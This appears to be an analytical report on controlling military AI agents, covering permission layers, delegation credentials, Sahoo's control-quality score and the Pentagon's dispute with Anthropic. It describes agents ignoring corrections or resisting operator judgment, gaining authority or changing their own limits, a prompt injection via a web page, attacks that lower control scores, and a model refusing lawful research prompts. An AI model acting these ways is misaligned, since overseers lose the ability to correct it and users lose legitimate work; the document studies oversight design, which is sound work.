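Here τ is the system's trust in its sensors, from 0 to 1. G is a gate that depends on τ, and D is a damping term that depends on how τ is changing. The result, A, sets a vehicle to one of four levels: full speed, half speed, quarter speed while it returns home, or motors off. In 350 simulated runs, the design took unsafe actions 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for a simple on-off threshold. Oktenli ran these simulations himself and has four provisional patents on such designs. He proposed 75 physical runs on a small rover whose parts cost $484.

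*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) argues that a permission layer for moving machines needs another action to substitute for any it refuses. Turning the motors off, for example, is a sensible last resort for a rover but not for a helicopter. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot should go ahead only if the estimated distance to an obstacle, minus the uncertainty in that estimate, is at least its stopping distance. If the estimate is 3 metres, the uncertainty 0.5 metres and the stopping distance 2.8 metres, the robot can count on only 2.5 metres and should slow down. The layer also has to keep working after it approves an action. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), the layer monitors the robot as it moves and can interrupt the action or start a recovery.

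### Credentials that can only narrow

AI agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. A major cannot give a captain powers that the major lacks, but software follows this rule only if someone builds it in. An agent that shares its password with another agent also shares all of its permissions.

One solution is a macaroon, a digital permit whose holders can add restrictions but can't remove them. Each time a holder adds a restriction, the software computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction, and passes on only the new signature. The recipient can't work out the old signature from the new one, so it can't recreate the earlier, broader permit. The issuer has the original key, so it can recompute the chain of signatures and check the permit.

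If P₀ is the set of actions that the commander allowed, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the restrictions that each agent adds, the last agent in the chain may do only what is in all of them:

Pₙ = P₀ ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

A commander might permit a planning agent to fly reconnaissance with eight drones inside a marked area until 06:00. The planning agent could then give a second agent a permit for drone 3, over the northern road, until 04:00. If an enemy takes over the second agent, the permit still covers only that drone and that road. No message can extend it to strikes, because the commander's original permit did not include them.

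The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, similarly recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges. Any delegation they start without approval should at least expire and leave a record of who granted what. The guidance also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The US National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, helped write the guidance, yet within two months the Pentagon had launched Agent Network, whose first uses include predictive targeting.

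Narrowing each permit does not limit what the permits allow in total. If a planning agent may send up to 50,000 litres of fuel, it could give each of ten helpers a permit for 20,000 litres. Together, the permits would allow 200,000 litres. Information can also add up. An agent with separate permission to read ship schedules, leave calendars and fuel orders might work out the date of an operation that none of them mentions. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting this accumulation one of the main unsolved problems.

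### Rules of permission and duty

Most software for checking permissions can only allow or refuse an action. Military orders are often more complicated, such as "you may fire, but report it at once". Joshi and colleagues use a language with four kinds of rule: permissions, prohibitions, duties that come with a permission, and waivers that release an agent from a duty. Further rules determine which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

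A force could use the four kinds like this:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may move reconnaissance drones inside the marked area |
| Prohibition | The agent may not fly a drone over a medical site |
| Duty | After moving a drone, the agent must tell any unit that loses coverage |
| Waiver | The agent need not tell a unit that is under radio silence |

If a theatre headquarters forbids flights near a border and a brigade permits one, the software needs a rule for which order has priority. Joshi and colleagues make that rule explicit and let a higher authority control it, so the result doesn't depend on which order someone entered first. Their software can also apply a rule to a whole category. Once someone has recorded that field hospitals and ambulances are types of medical site, a single prohibition on the category covers both, along with any type added later.

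The layer can block a forbidden flight but cannot make an agent carry out a duty. In the prototype, the software registers the duty as soon as it permits the action and tracks the deadline, but if the agent misses it, the alarm comes after the drone has already moved.

Permission checks outside the model suit only some rules. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) suggests enforcing a rule during operation when the check can observe the event beforehand, the rule gives a definite answer, the force can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. "Stay inside this area" easily meets these conditions. The law of war also requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive compared with the military advantage, but that rule fails the test because it gives no definite answer without a person's judgment. A permission check can still require a named officer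 to record that judgment before the weapon fires.

Even a definite rule can fail if the data is wrong. A permission check that prohibited strikes on schools would still have allowed the missile strike at Minab, because the targeting database listed the school as part of a military compound. To stop the strike, the check would have needed a different rule, such as one that holds any strike until someone has checked recent images of the target.

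### Sahoo's framework

Permission checks show whether an action is within an agent's limits, but not whether a commander still has good control of the agent. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) treats control as a quantity that rises and falls during a mission. It starts from six ways humans can lose control of a military agent and gives each a measure from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

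| Failure | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does | Actual change ÷ intended change, compared with a target |
| Belief resistance | The agent puts its own evidence above the operator's assessment | 1 − largest gap between their levels of confidence ÷ the maximum gap |
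| Commitment irreversibility | Small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Share of an "irreversibility budget" that is left |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | 1 − time since the last confirmed check-in ÷ the maximum time |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to a compromised one until operators lose the group | Share of agents that respond and follow orders |

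The irreversibility budget is the most original part, and it addresses Oktenli's worry about harmless steps that form a harmful sequence. Every action a has a score ι(a), from 0 for something fully reversible, such as reading a database, to 1 for something final, such as sending a weapons release. The layer keeps a running sum of the scores:

I_C(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

The commander sets a budget, I_B, for the mission. When the sum, I_C, reaches the budget, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. The agent also has to show its planned actions and how much of the budget they are expected to use, so that a commander can see what they are leading to. The measure for the budget is the fraction remaining, n₄ = 1 − I_C ÷ I_B.

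The Control Quality Score is the smallest of the six measures:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

When the lowest of several measures sets the limit on an agent's authority, a drone that ignores corrections gains no authority by checking in on time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) also proposes limits on an agent's authority that don't let strength on one measure make up for weakness on another.

The score then determines how much the agent may do:

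| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | Check-ins become more frequent, and operators send more test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | The agent may take only reversible actions, and its budget is frozen |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | The agent protects itself and holds position, and a person must authorise each action |
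| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent returns to base, holds position or powers down |

The test commands are small, harmless corrections that look like ordinary orders, such as a request to turn a secondary sensor slightly. An agent that starts to ignore these may soon ignore important ones. Sahoo wants the layer to restrict the agent by taking away its tools, because an agent might find a reason not to follow a request to limit itself.

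Some of the measures would be hard to obtain in a real operation. To measure belief resistance, the operator would have to state a confidence level for each important assessment, and keep it up to date. The measure also falls whenever the agent and the operator disagree, even if the agent is right. It would have rated the USS Vincennes crew's control as poor when they wrongly overruled their combat system, but Sahoo's remedy, a rule that the agent defers to an explicit override, would not have corrected the mistake.

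### Eight drones at a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the framework with a hypothetical scenario, using invented numbers, in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Sahoo says the measures still need calibration, and the thresholds between levels are untested.

| Minute | Meaning | Correction | Belief | Budget | Check-in | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
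| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 45 | ≥ 0.86 | ≥ 0.86 | ≥ 0.86 | ≥ 0.86 | ≥ 0.86 | ≥ 0.86 | 0.86 |

The mission starts normally, with a score of 0.92. At minute 23, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones accept the data as real, the belief measure drops, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander sees an alert, orders more frequent check-ins and sends the three drones a test command.

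At minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to ignore the false target. One of them acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target. The score falls to 0.58, which restricts the whole group to reversible actions. Five minutes later, the commander resets the beliefs that drone formed from the false data, and the system flags the bad source for the other drones. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 after a scheduled check-in at minute 45, and the mission returns to normal.

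The scenario shows the advantage of using the minimum of the six measures instead of the average. At minute 23 the average was 0.87, which would have counted as normal even though three drones were chasing a target that didn't exist.

But using the minimum as the score can also hide a problem. The belief measure alone sets the score at minute 28, although Sahoo writes that the score reflects the combined effect of the false belief and the ignored correction. If the drone had obeyed perfectly, the score would still have been 0.58. A commander who looked only at the score would not know that a drone was ignoring an order, which seems more alarming than a disagreement about a target.

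The correction measure also depends heavily on its target. At minute 28, the drone made 40 per cent of the intended change, and Sahoo divides this by a target of 60 per cent to get 0.67. But the scenario seems to use the raw ratio at minutes 0 and 33. The raw ratio at minute 28 would have been 0.40, at the bottom of the restricted level, and a slightly worse response would have suspended the mission. Whoever sets the target therefore has considerable influence over when a commander loses the use of the drones.

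### Who refills the budget

Each of the eight drones in the scenario has an irreversibility budget of 5, and the group has a budget of 25. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the drones cannot all use their full budgets. If they use the group budget evenly, each can use 3.125 before it runs out. The group budget partly addresses the problem of permits that are each narrow but together allow too much.

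The five levels make the real limits tighter. A drone that has used more than 2 of its budget of 5 has less than 0.6 of it left, which triggers the restricted level and freezes the rest. Since no single action uses more than 1, a drone can use at most 3 before its budget freezes. Eight drones could therefore use at most 24, and would never reach the group limit of 25 unless someone renewed their budgets. Sahoo's separate low-budget alert, at 0.3 remaining, would also come too late to be useful.

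Someone appears to have renewed a budget in the scenario. Spending only accumulates, so the share of the budget left cannot rise by itself. That share was 0.71 at minutes 28 and 33, but it must have been at least 0.86 at minute 45, because the score was 0.86 and the score is the minimum. Sahoo describes only a routine check-in at that point.

If the score of 0.71 refers to one drone's budget, that drone had spent 1.45 of its 5. To raise the score to 0.86, someone would have had to write off at least 0.75 of that spending or increase the budget from 5 to about 10.4, and neither would undo anything the drone had done. Without a renewal, the score could not have risen above 0.71, and the drones would have stayed under elevated monitoring for the rest of the mission.

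This may just be a slip in a worked example, but a real system would need a clear rule on who may refill the budget. Sahoo's appendix gives the job to operational commanders, who also set the original budget. They know the mission best but also have the strongest reason to keep it going. Because the drones freeze after using about 40 per cent of their budgets, renewals would be frequent, and a commander might soon approve them without much thought. One option is to let the mission commander renew individual budgets while a higher headquarters controls the group budget. The group limit of 25 would then become useful by capping the total of all renewals.

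### When stopping is the wrong default

Oktenli's remaining design property is that the system aborts when authorisation is missing. The Australian guidance has a similar default, in which an uncertain agent stops and refers the matter to a person. This causes a short delay in an office, but in a war an enemy can try to stop the agent by blocking its authorisation.

The simplest way for an enemy to exploit permission checks is to jam the radio link. If every strike needs a fresh approval, jamming can stop a whole force from striking. Sahoo describes a subtler attack, which he calls "denial-of-governance", in which an enemy lowers the control score. In his scenario, false data helped to restrict eight drones for five minutes. An enemy might also fake evidence that a good sensor has been compromised, so that operators delete accurate information from the drones' memory. Sahoo suggests keeping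 the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. This would make these attacks harder to plan, but it would also make the drones less predictable for their own side.

The best way to handle jamming is to grant permission before the mission, as with the loitering munition over open desert. The drone can carry a signed permit with an expiry time, which the onboard layer checks without a radio link. Jamming then stops only the actions for which the commander chose to require fresh approval.

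A longer permit makes a drone harder for an enemy to disarm by jamming, but also harder for its commander to recall during the jamming. If a permit lasts ten minutes and headquarters renews it by radio, an enemy has to jam the link for up to ten minutes before the drone stops. A commander who learns during the jamming that the target is a refugee convoy may have to wait just as long, and a drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in that time.

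Missile defence is a harder case for Oktenli's rule, because inaction can kill. He justifies the rule in his essay by pointing to irreversible actions against live targets, but deaths from a failure to intercept a missile are irreversible too. The Air Force's 2003 rule requiring approval for each Patriot shot carried that risk.

Which default is better depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a track on the radar is a hostile missile, L the number of people it would kill, and F the number who would die if the track were a friendly aircraft and the battery shot it down. If an interceptor always hits, firing saves more lives on average when

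p × L > (1 − p) × F

Suppose a target is either a missile that would kill 20 people or an aircraft with a crew of two. It is better to fire if the probability that the target is a missile is above 2 ÷ 22, or about 9 per cent. If the aircraft could be an airliner with 200 people on board, the probability would have to be above about 91 per cent. So a commander could reasonably set a battery to fire by default in a closed war zone and to hold fire by default near a civilian air route.

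This calculation helps choose a default, but it doesn't show that the system is good enough. Even Patriot's unacceptable 18 per cent rate of friendly shootdowns in 2003 would easily pass the test with a crew of two. If the default is to fire, the enemy could also create a false missile track to make a battery shoot down its own side's aircraft.

A modified form of Oktenli's rule still applies. The layer should stop the action unless a standing delegation, like the one behind Patriot's automatic mode, covers the situation. The layer adds enforcement of the delegation's limits and a record of who set them.

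### Who can change the permissions

An enforcement layer follows its settings. If a general forbids strikes without approval but a technician changes the setting to allow them, the agent can strike without approval. The technician has no authority over the operation but has in practice overruled the general. Whoever can edit the permissions therefore holds much of the power that the chain of command is supposed to give to commanders.

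Edits to an agent's permissions may not look like command decisions. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, divide an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. They object that developers bury these choices in prompts, tool descriptions and software policies instead of stating them as explicit requirements that people can review. Letting an agent reroute an ammunition convoy on its own, when before it could only propose doing so, might take one line of code, and the person who writes that line may be a contractor who thinks of it as fixing a delay.

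Limits can also loosen gradually, through changes that no one would object to individually. Joshi and colleagues call this "authority creep" and cite Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, on how it happens in finance. A firm introduces an agent in a cautious pilot project to support human decisions. Staff then relax its confirmation requirements and raise its thresholds bit by bit, until it can take high-risk actions under rules meant for the pilot project, even though no one decided to give it that authority.

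Something similar could happen in a headquarters. Suppose the supply agent can at first move 1,000 litres of fuel without asking, and each month someone raises the limit by 10 per cent because the approvals are a nuisance. After a year the limit is about 3,100 litres, although no officer decided to triple it. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests for approval lead people to confirm them mechanically or grant broad permissions that the system remembers. Busy wartime staff would have even more reason to do this than a bank.

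Joshi and colleagues propose that the rules should also govern the threshold. Raising it would require authorisation, like any other policy change, and the log would show which version of the rules was in force for each decision. An investigator could find out who had allowed the agent to move 3,100 litres, and when. But the log in their prototype is not tamper-proof, so a force would also need to keep it where neither the agents nor the people who edit the permissions could alter it.

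A record of changes does not show who is entitled to make them. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that when an organisation writes its own enforcement rules, it may determine what an agent can access without establishing the authority under which the agent acts. In a military system, the enforcement layer could be designed to accept a new permission only if an officer with the right to grant it had digitally signed it. Technicians would still install the permission but could not grant it themselves. A commander could tighten limits immediately, but loosening them might require a second signature from a higher headquarters.

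Someone would still control the list of officers whose signatures count, and someone would maintain the software that checks those signatures. If the supplier maintains the software and can update it remotely, the supplier can remove a limit that the whole chain of command has signed.

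## Buying power: what contracts can require and suppliers can refuse

The contract is the armed forces' main protection against a supplier that loosens an agent's limits. A buyer can influence a system's design and behaviour through requirements, tests, contracts and funding. This influence, called acquisition leverage, is strongest before the buyer signs and usually weakens as units come to depend on the product.

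### Who can insist on what

Several offices hold this leverage in turn, and most of them have no part in operations.

| Stage | Who decides | What they can insist on | When they lose the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The command or service that wants the agent | Which actions it may take alone | At signature, if the wording is vague |
| Choice of supplier | The contracting officer, following the Secretary's policy | Terms that suit the mission | When units have built their work around one product |
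| Contract clauses | The contracting officer, often with standard language from the Pentagon's contracting policy office | Notice of updates, access to logs | At signature, unless the supplier agrees to a change |
| Testing | The services' testers, with oversight from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Evidence from realistic conditions | When the supplier changes the version they tested |
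| Approval to operate | The official who accepts the security risk for a network | Fixes before the agent connects | When the software changes under an approval that still stands |
| Updates | The programme office that manages the product | A new test before each release | When updates install themselves |
| Renewal | The contracting officer and the service that pays | Better terms, or a different supplier | When no replacement is ready |

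A request for an "agentic" logistics assistant is too vague to guide bidders. One bidder could offer a chatbot that reads stock reports and another an agent that places orders, and the Pentagon would struggle to reject either. The winning firm's programmers would then decide how much the agent does by itself. A more useful request might set terms that a tester can check one by one. For example, it could allow the agent to read stock levels at every depot, propose any transfer, and send up to 1,000 litres of fuel without approval, but forbid it from changing its own limits.

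The Pentagon's software acquisition pathway dates from 2020, and Hegseth made it the preferred route in March 2025. Because software buyers rarely know everything they want at the start, the pathway lets a programme begin with a short statement of needs and refine the product with its users, releasing new versions at least once a year. The programme also needs a written agreement on how users will take part and who can make decisions for them. That agreement would be a good place to name the officer who may widen an agent's limits.

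After an official approves software to run on a network, it can change many times before the approval expires. If an approval lasts three years and the supplier releases an update every two weeks, the agent will change 78 times. The Pentagon can instead approve a supplier's process for making updates, which works well for security patches. But the same process could cover both a fix to a login page and a change that lets an agent order fuel on its own. A contract can require a new signature for any update that lets the agent do more without a person.

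Data rights affect whether the buyer can switch suppliers. When the Pentagon pays for the whole development of a piece of software, it normally gets broad rights to use and modify it. But it generally takes commercial software, which includes most AI models, on the same licence as other customers. If officers spend a year correcting an agent's convoy plans and the supplier keeps the corrections, a rival's agent has to start from the beginning, and the Pentagon loses much of its bargaining power at renewal. Investigators also need the agent's logs after something goes wrong, so the Pentagon should ask for both the corrections and the logs before it signs the contract.

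The Pentagon can ask a lot of its AI suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes standard contract language that the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent to buyers in October to enforce President Trump's rules on politically neutral AI. Under the White House guidance behind these templates, a company that resells another company's model may have to disclose the hidden instructions, extra training and filters it has added. Agencies should, where practicable, add the rules to existing contracts before extending them, and they can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The guidance does not bind national security systems, but a contracting officer could reasonably want the same disclosures for a military agent, because hidden instructions and filters help determine what an agent does unasked and what it refuses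 to do.

Outsiders can rarely check which terms the Pentagon has obtained. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for the records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier is outside the chain of command, but it may control abilities that a commander needs, which makes it a rival to the chain of command in practice. In 2026 the Pentagon came to see Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as such a rival. The fullest public account of their dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

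American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. The two uses they prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

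In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

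Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into all the Pentagon's AI contracts in January. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company three days to accept the language or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the California case that using the act would have implied that the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it.

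Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government has since conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on outside business. On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, which the Pentagon had made under two laws.

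The reasons for the designation came mainly from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also negotiated with Amodei. Pentagon regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael explained that his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after reorganisations in 2025, but Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The rule seems sensible, since an official in a hard negotiation is badly placed to judge how dangerous the other side is. On the morning that Anthropic received the notice, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

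Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and claimed the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) relays media reports that the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the contractor was Palantir.

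Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, which weakens Michael's fear of a remote shutdown. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation. But an offer to grant exceptions by telephone is more serious, because an officer would have to ask a company for permission during an operation.

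### Two rulings on one designation

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the designation went beyond what the procurement law at issue in her court allows. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and openly refusing a contract term did not seem to her to be such a risk.

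The Pentagon had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges under that act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

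The 2018 act covers risks from "any person", not just an adversary, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The majority answered the point that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model by saying that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

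The two courts also drew different conclusions from a small incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some researchers' prompts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the incident among the evidence that led the appeals court to find the Pentagon's fears reasonable. Judge Lin noted that the agency was using the commercial Claude, not the one for national security, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to solve the problem. The incident is fair evidence that training can block lawful work, but because it involved the commercial model, it is weak evidence about a model meant for soldiers.

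The majority is right that a supplier can change a model's behaviour between versions. But the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude tested each new model themselves. If a new version refused too many requests, the Pentagon could keep the old one while it found another supplier. That could leave troops with an outdated model for some months, which is a real drawback but much less dangerous than an agent that stops working in battle.

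Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, read the act as aimed at deceptive and subversive conduct, because its list of forbidden acts includes sabotage. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The sums involved support this warning. Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, so losing the whole $200 million agreement, about 0.01 per cent of that value, would hardly have mattered. The designation threatened far more because it barred other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

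The designation under the 2018 act is still in force, but Judge Lin's order blocks the other one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court did not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

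In the meantime, contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using them. Part of the Pentagon may have used them too, since Judge Lin's order cites April news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities.

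Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic had insisted on two much narrower limits in the negotiations.

### Who may decide what a model will not do

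The Pentagon's best argument is that limits on the military's use of AI should be under democratic control. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and a court-martial can try an officer, but neither voters nor Congress chose Anthropic's executives. A commander who loses a capability because a company disapproves of the mission is still responsible for the mission. If a contract allows "all lawful uses", the law still applies, and people with the authority to set limits decide what they are. It is hard to see why a software company should choose targets when a company that makes artillery shells does not.

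Anthropic can reply that it was describing the limits of its product. An aircraft manufacturer similarly publishes a maximum speed because it knows what the aircraft can withstand, and nobody treats that as taking command of the air force. Anthropic trained Claude and has studied how it fails, so its view that Claude is not ready to select human targets deserves weight. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. When a company refuses a use before the sale and helps the buyer leave, the buyer can still carry out the same operation with other tools, so the company has not vetoed it.

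This reply works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic would presumably still object to mass surveillance of Americans if Claude became perfectly reliable, because its objection is partly to what the law permits. Companies can refuse work for moral reasons, but that gives them no special authority over what the state may do.

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" also sets only a loose limit. Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon approve its own autonomous weapons, so the contract leaves most of the decision about these weapons to the buyer.

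The most reasonable division of authority between the supplier and the Pentagon depends on timing. Before anyone signs, a supplier should be free to state openly what it will not sell, and the Pentagon should be free to buy elsewhere. Judge Lin treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers as undisputed. Once a commander relies on an agent, the supplier should not be able to add a limit or decide on exceptions mission by mission. Anthropic's two limits fit this division, but the exceptions by telephone do not.

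Switching suppliers helps a buyer only if the others have different limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It is unclear how these terms fit with Hegseth's order that every contract allow any lawful use. If all the leading suppliers adopted such terms, a few companies would in effect be setting national policy. Congress would be better placed to decide. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls on Congress to act through the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, and OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

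### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

The White House issued NSPM-11 while both lawsuits were under way. Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or stop the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule covers what a supplier is able to do as well as what it does, so a company that has never switched off a customer's system would still break it by keeping the ability to do so. The wording is ambiguous about whether a supplier could disable a system with approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* takes it to mean that suppliers may not disable models without approval. But the grammar suggests that approval matters only for modifications, and that a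 supplier must not be able to disable a system at all. On that reading, a company could hardly run a model for the military in its own data centre, because whoever runs the computers can turn them off.

Section 3(b) requires the Secretary and the heads of other agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault and usually means paying for work already done. An agency head may grant an exception of up to a year if national security requires it, and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

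The memorandum does not define what counts as a pattern of conduct. A supplier that twice disabled a fielded agent would surely show one, but it is less clear whether a company does so by refusing the same term in several negotiations, since it has not breached a contract it never signed. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that agencies will turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, which would at least give suppliers a clearer standard.

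### When the supplier finds a fault

These clauses could delay a safety correction. Suppose that on a Friday evening a supplier discovers that a sentence hidden in a web page can make its logistics agent send fuel to a unit that does not exist. The supplier writes a fix within an hour. If the fix counts as a material modification, the supplier needs approval from an official whom the memorandum does not name. If that official is away until Monday morning, 60 hours later, an agent that makes 200 decisions a minute will make 720,000 with the fault in place.

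There is still good reason to require approval, because a hurried fix can break something else, and a commander should know during an operation that an agent is about to behave differently. The clause changes little in a system like the one Judge Lin described, where the supplier has no access to the deployed model and the Pentagon tests any replacement. It matters more for drones and online services that the supplier updates directly.

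The penalties could make suppliers too cautious. A company that twice sends out an urgent fix without waiting for approval has arguably shown a pattern of conduct that section 3(b) punishes. A company that says nothing about a fault also undermines the reliability that section 2(c) requires, but it is harder to catch. The appeals court's ruling adds to the problem. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulating it, whatever the motive, a supplier that discovers its model gives dangerous advice has a reason to hesitate before training the next version to decline.

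The memorandum allows a better arrangement. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor them and take corrective action as needed. The government could control the off switch itself and keep an official on duty who can approve a fix at any hour. Contracts could require suppliers to report a serious fault within a day and protect them from penalties for doing so.

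Contracts could also approve some corrections in advance, such as a return to the last tested version or an update that only removes one of the agent's powers. Removing a logistics agent's power to release fuel is usually safe for a weekend, but removing an air-defence system's power to fire is not. The commander should therefore decide which corrections may happen automatically on each system, as with any other standing delegation.

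### Keeping models replaceable

A buyer that can easily change suppliers has less to fear from any one of them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, use the Anthropic dispute to argue that armed forces should design their systems so that suppliers are easy to replace. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over which AI outputs may inform which actions, how tasks pass between models, which version runs, what constraints apply, what records exist, and who gives final approval.

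Wei and Shu list five ways in which a supplier can weaken this control without giving an order, none of which requires bad intentions. The supplier can write restrictions into its terms or its model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or keep its workings hidden. In the fifth, staff gradually adjust their expectations to whatever the product can do.

Wei and Shu's remedy is to treat a commercial model as one replaceable part. The model receives data and produces analysis in a standard format. State-controlled software then routes the analysis, applies the state's limits, sends serious cases to a person, and logs everything. This software resembles an enforcement layer, but it also chooses between models. The decision to act comes after these checks, so replacing the model should not change who makes that decision. Their test for buyers is whether a mission could continue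 if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

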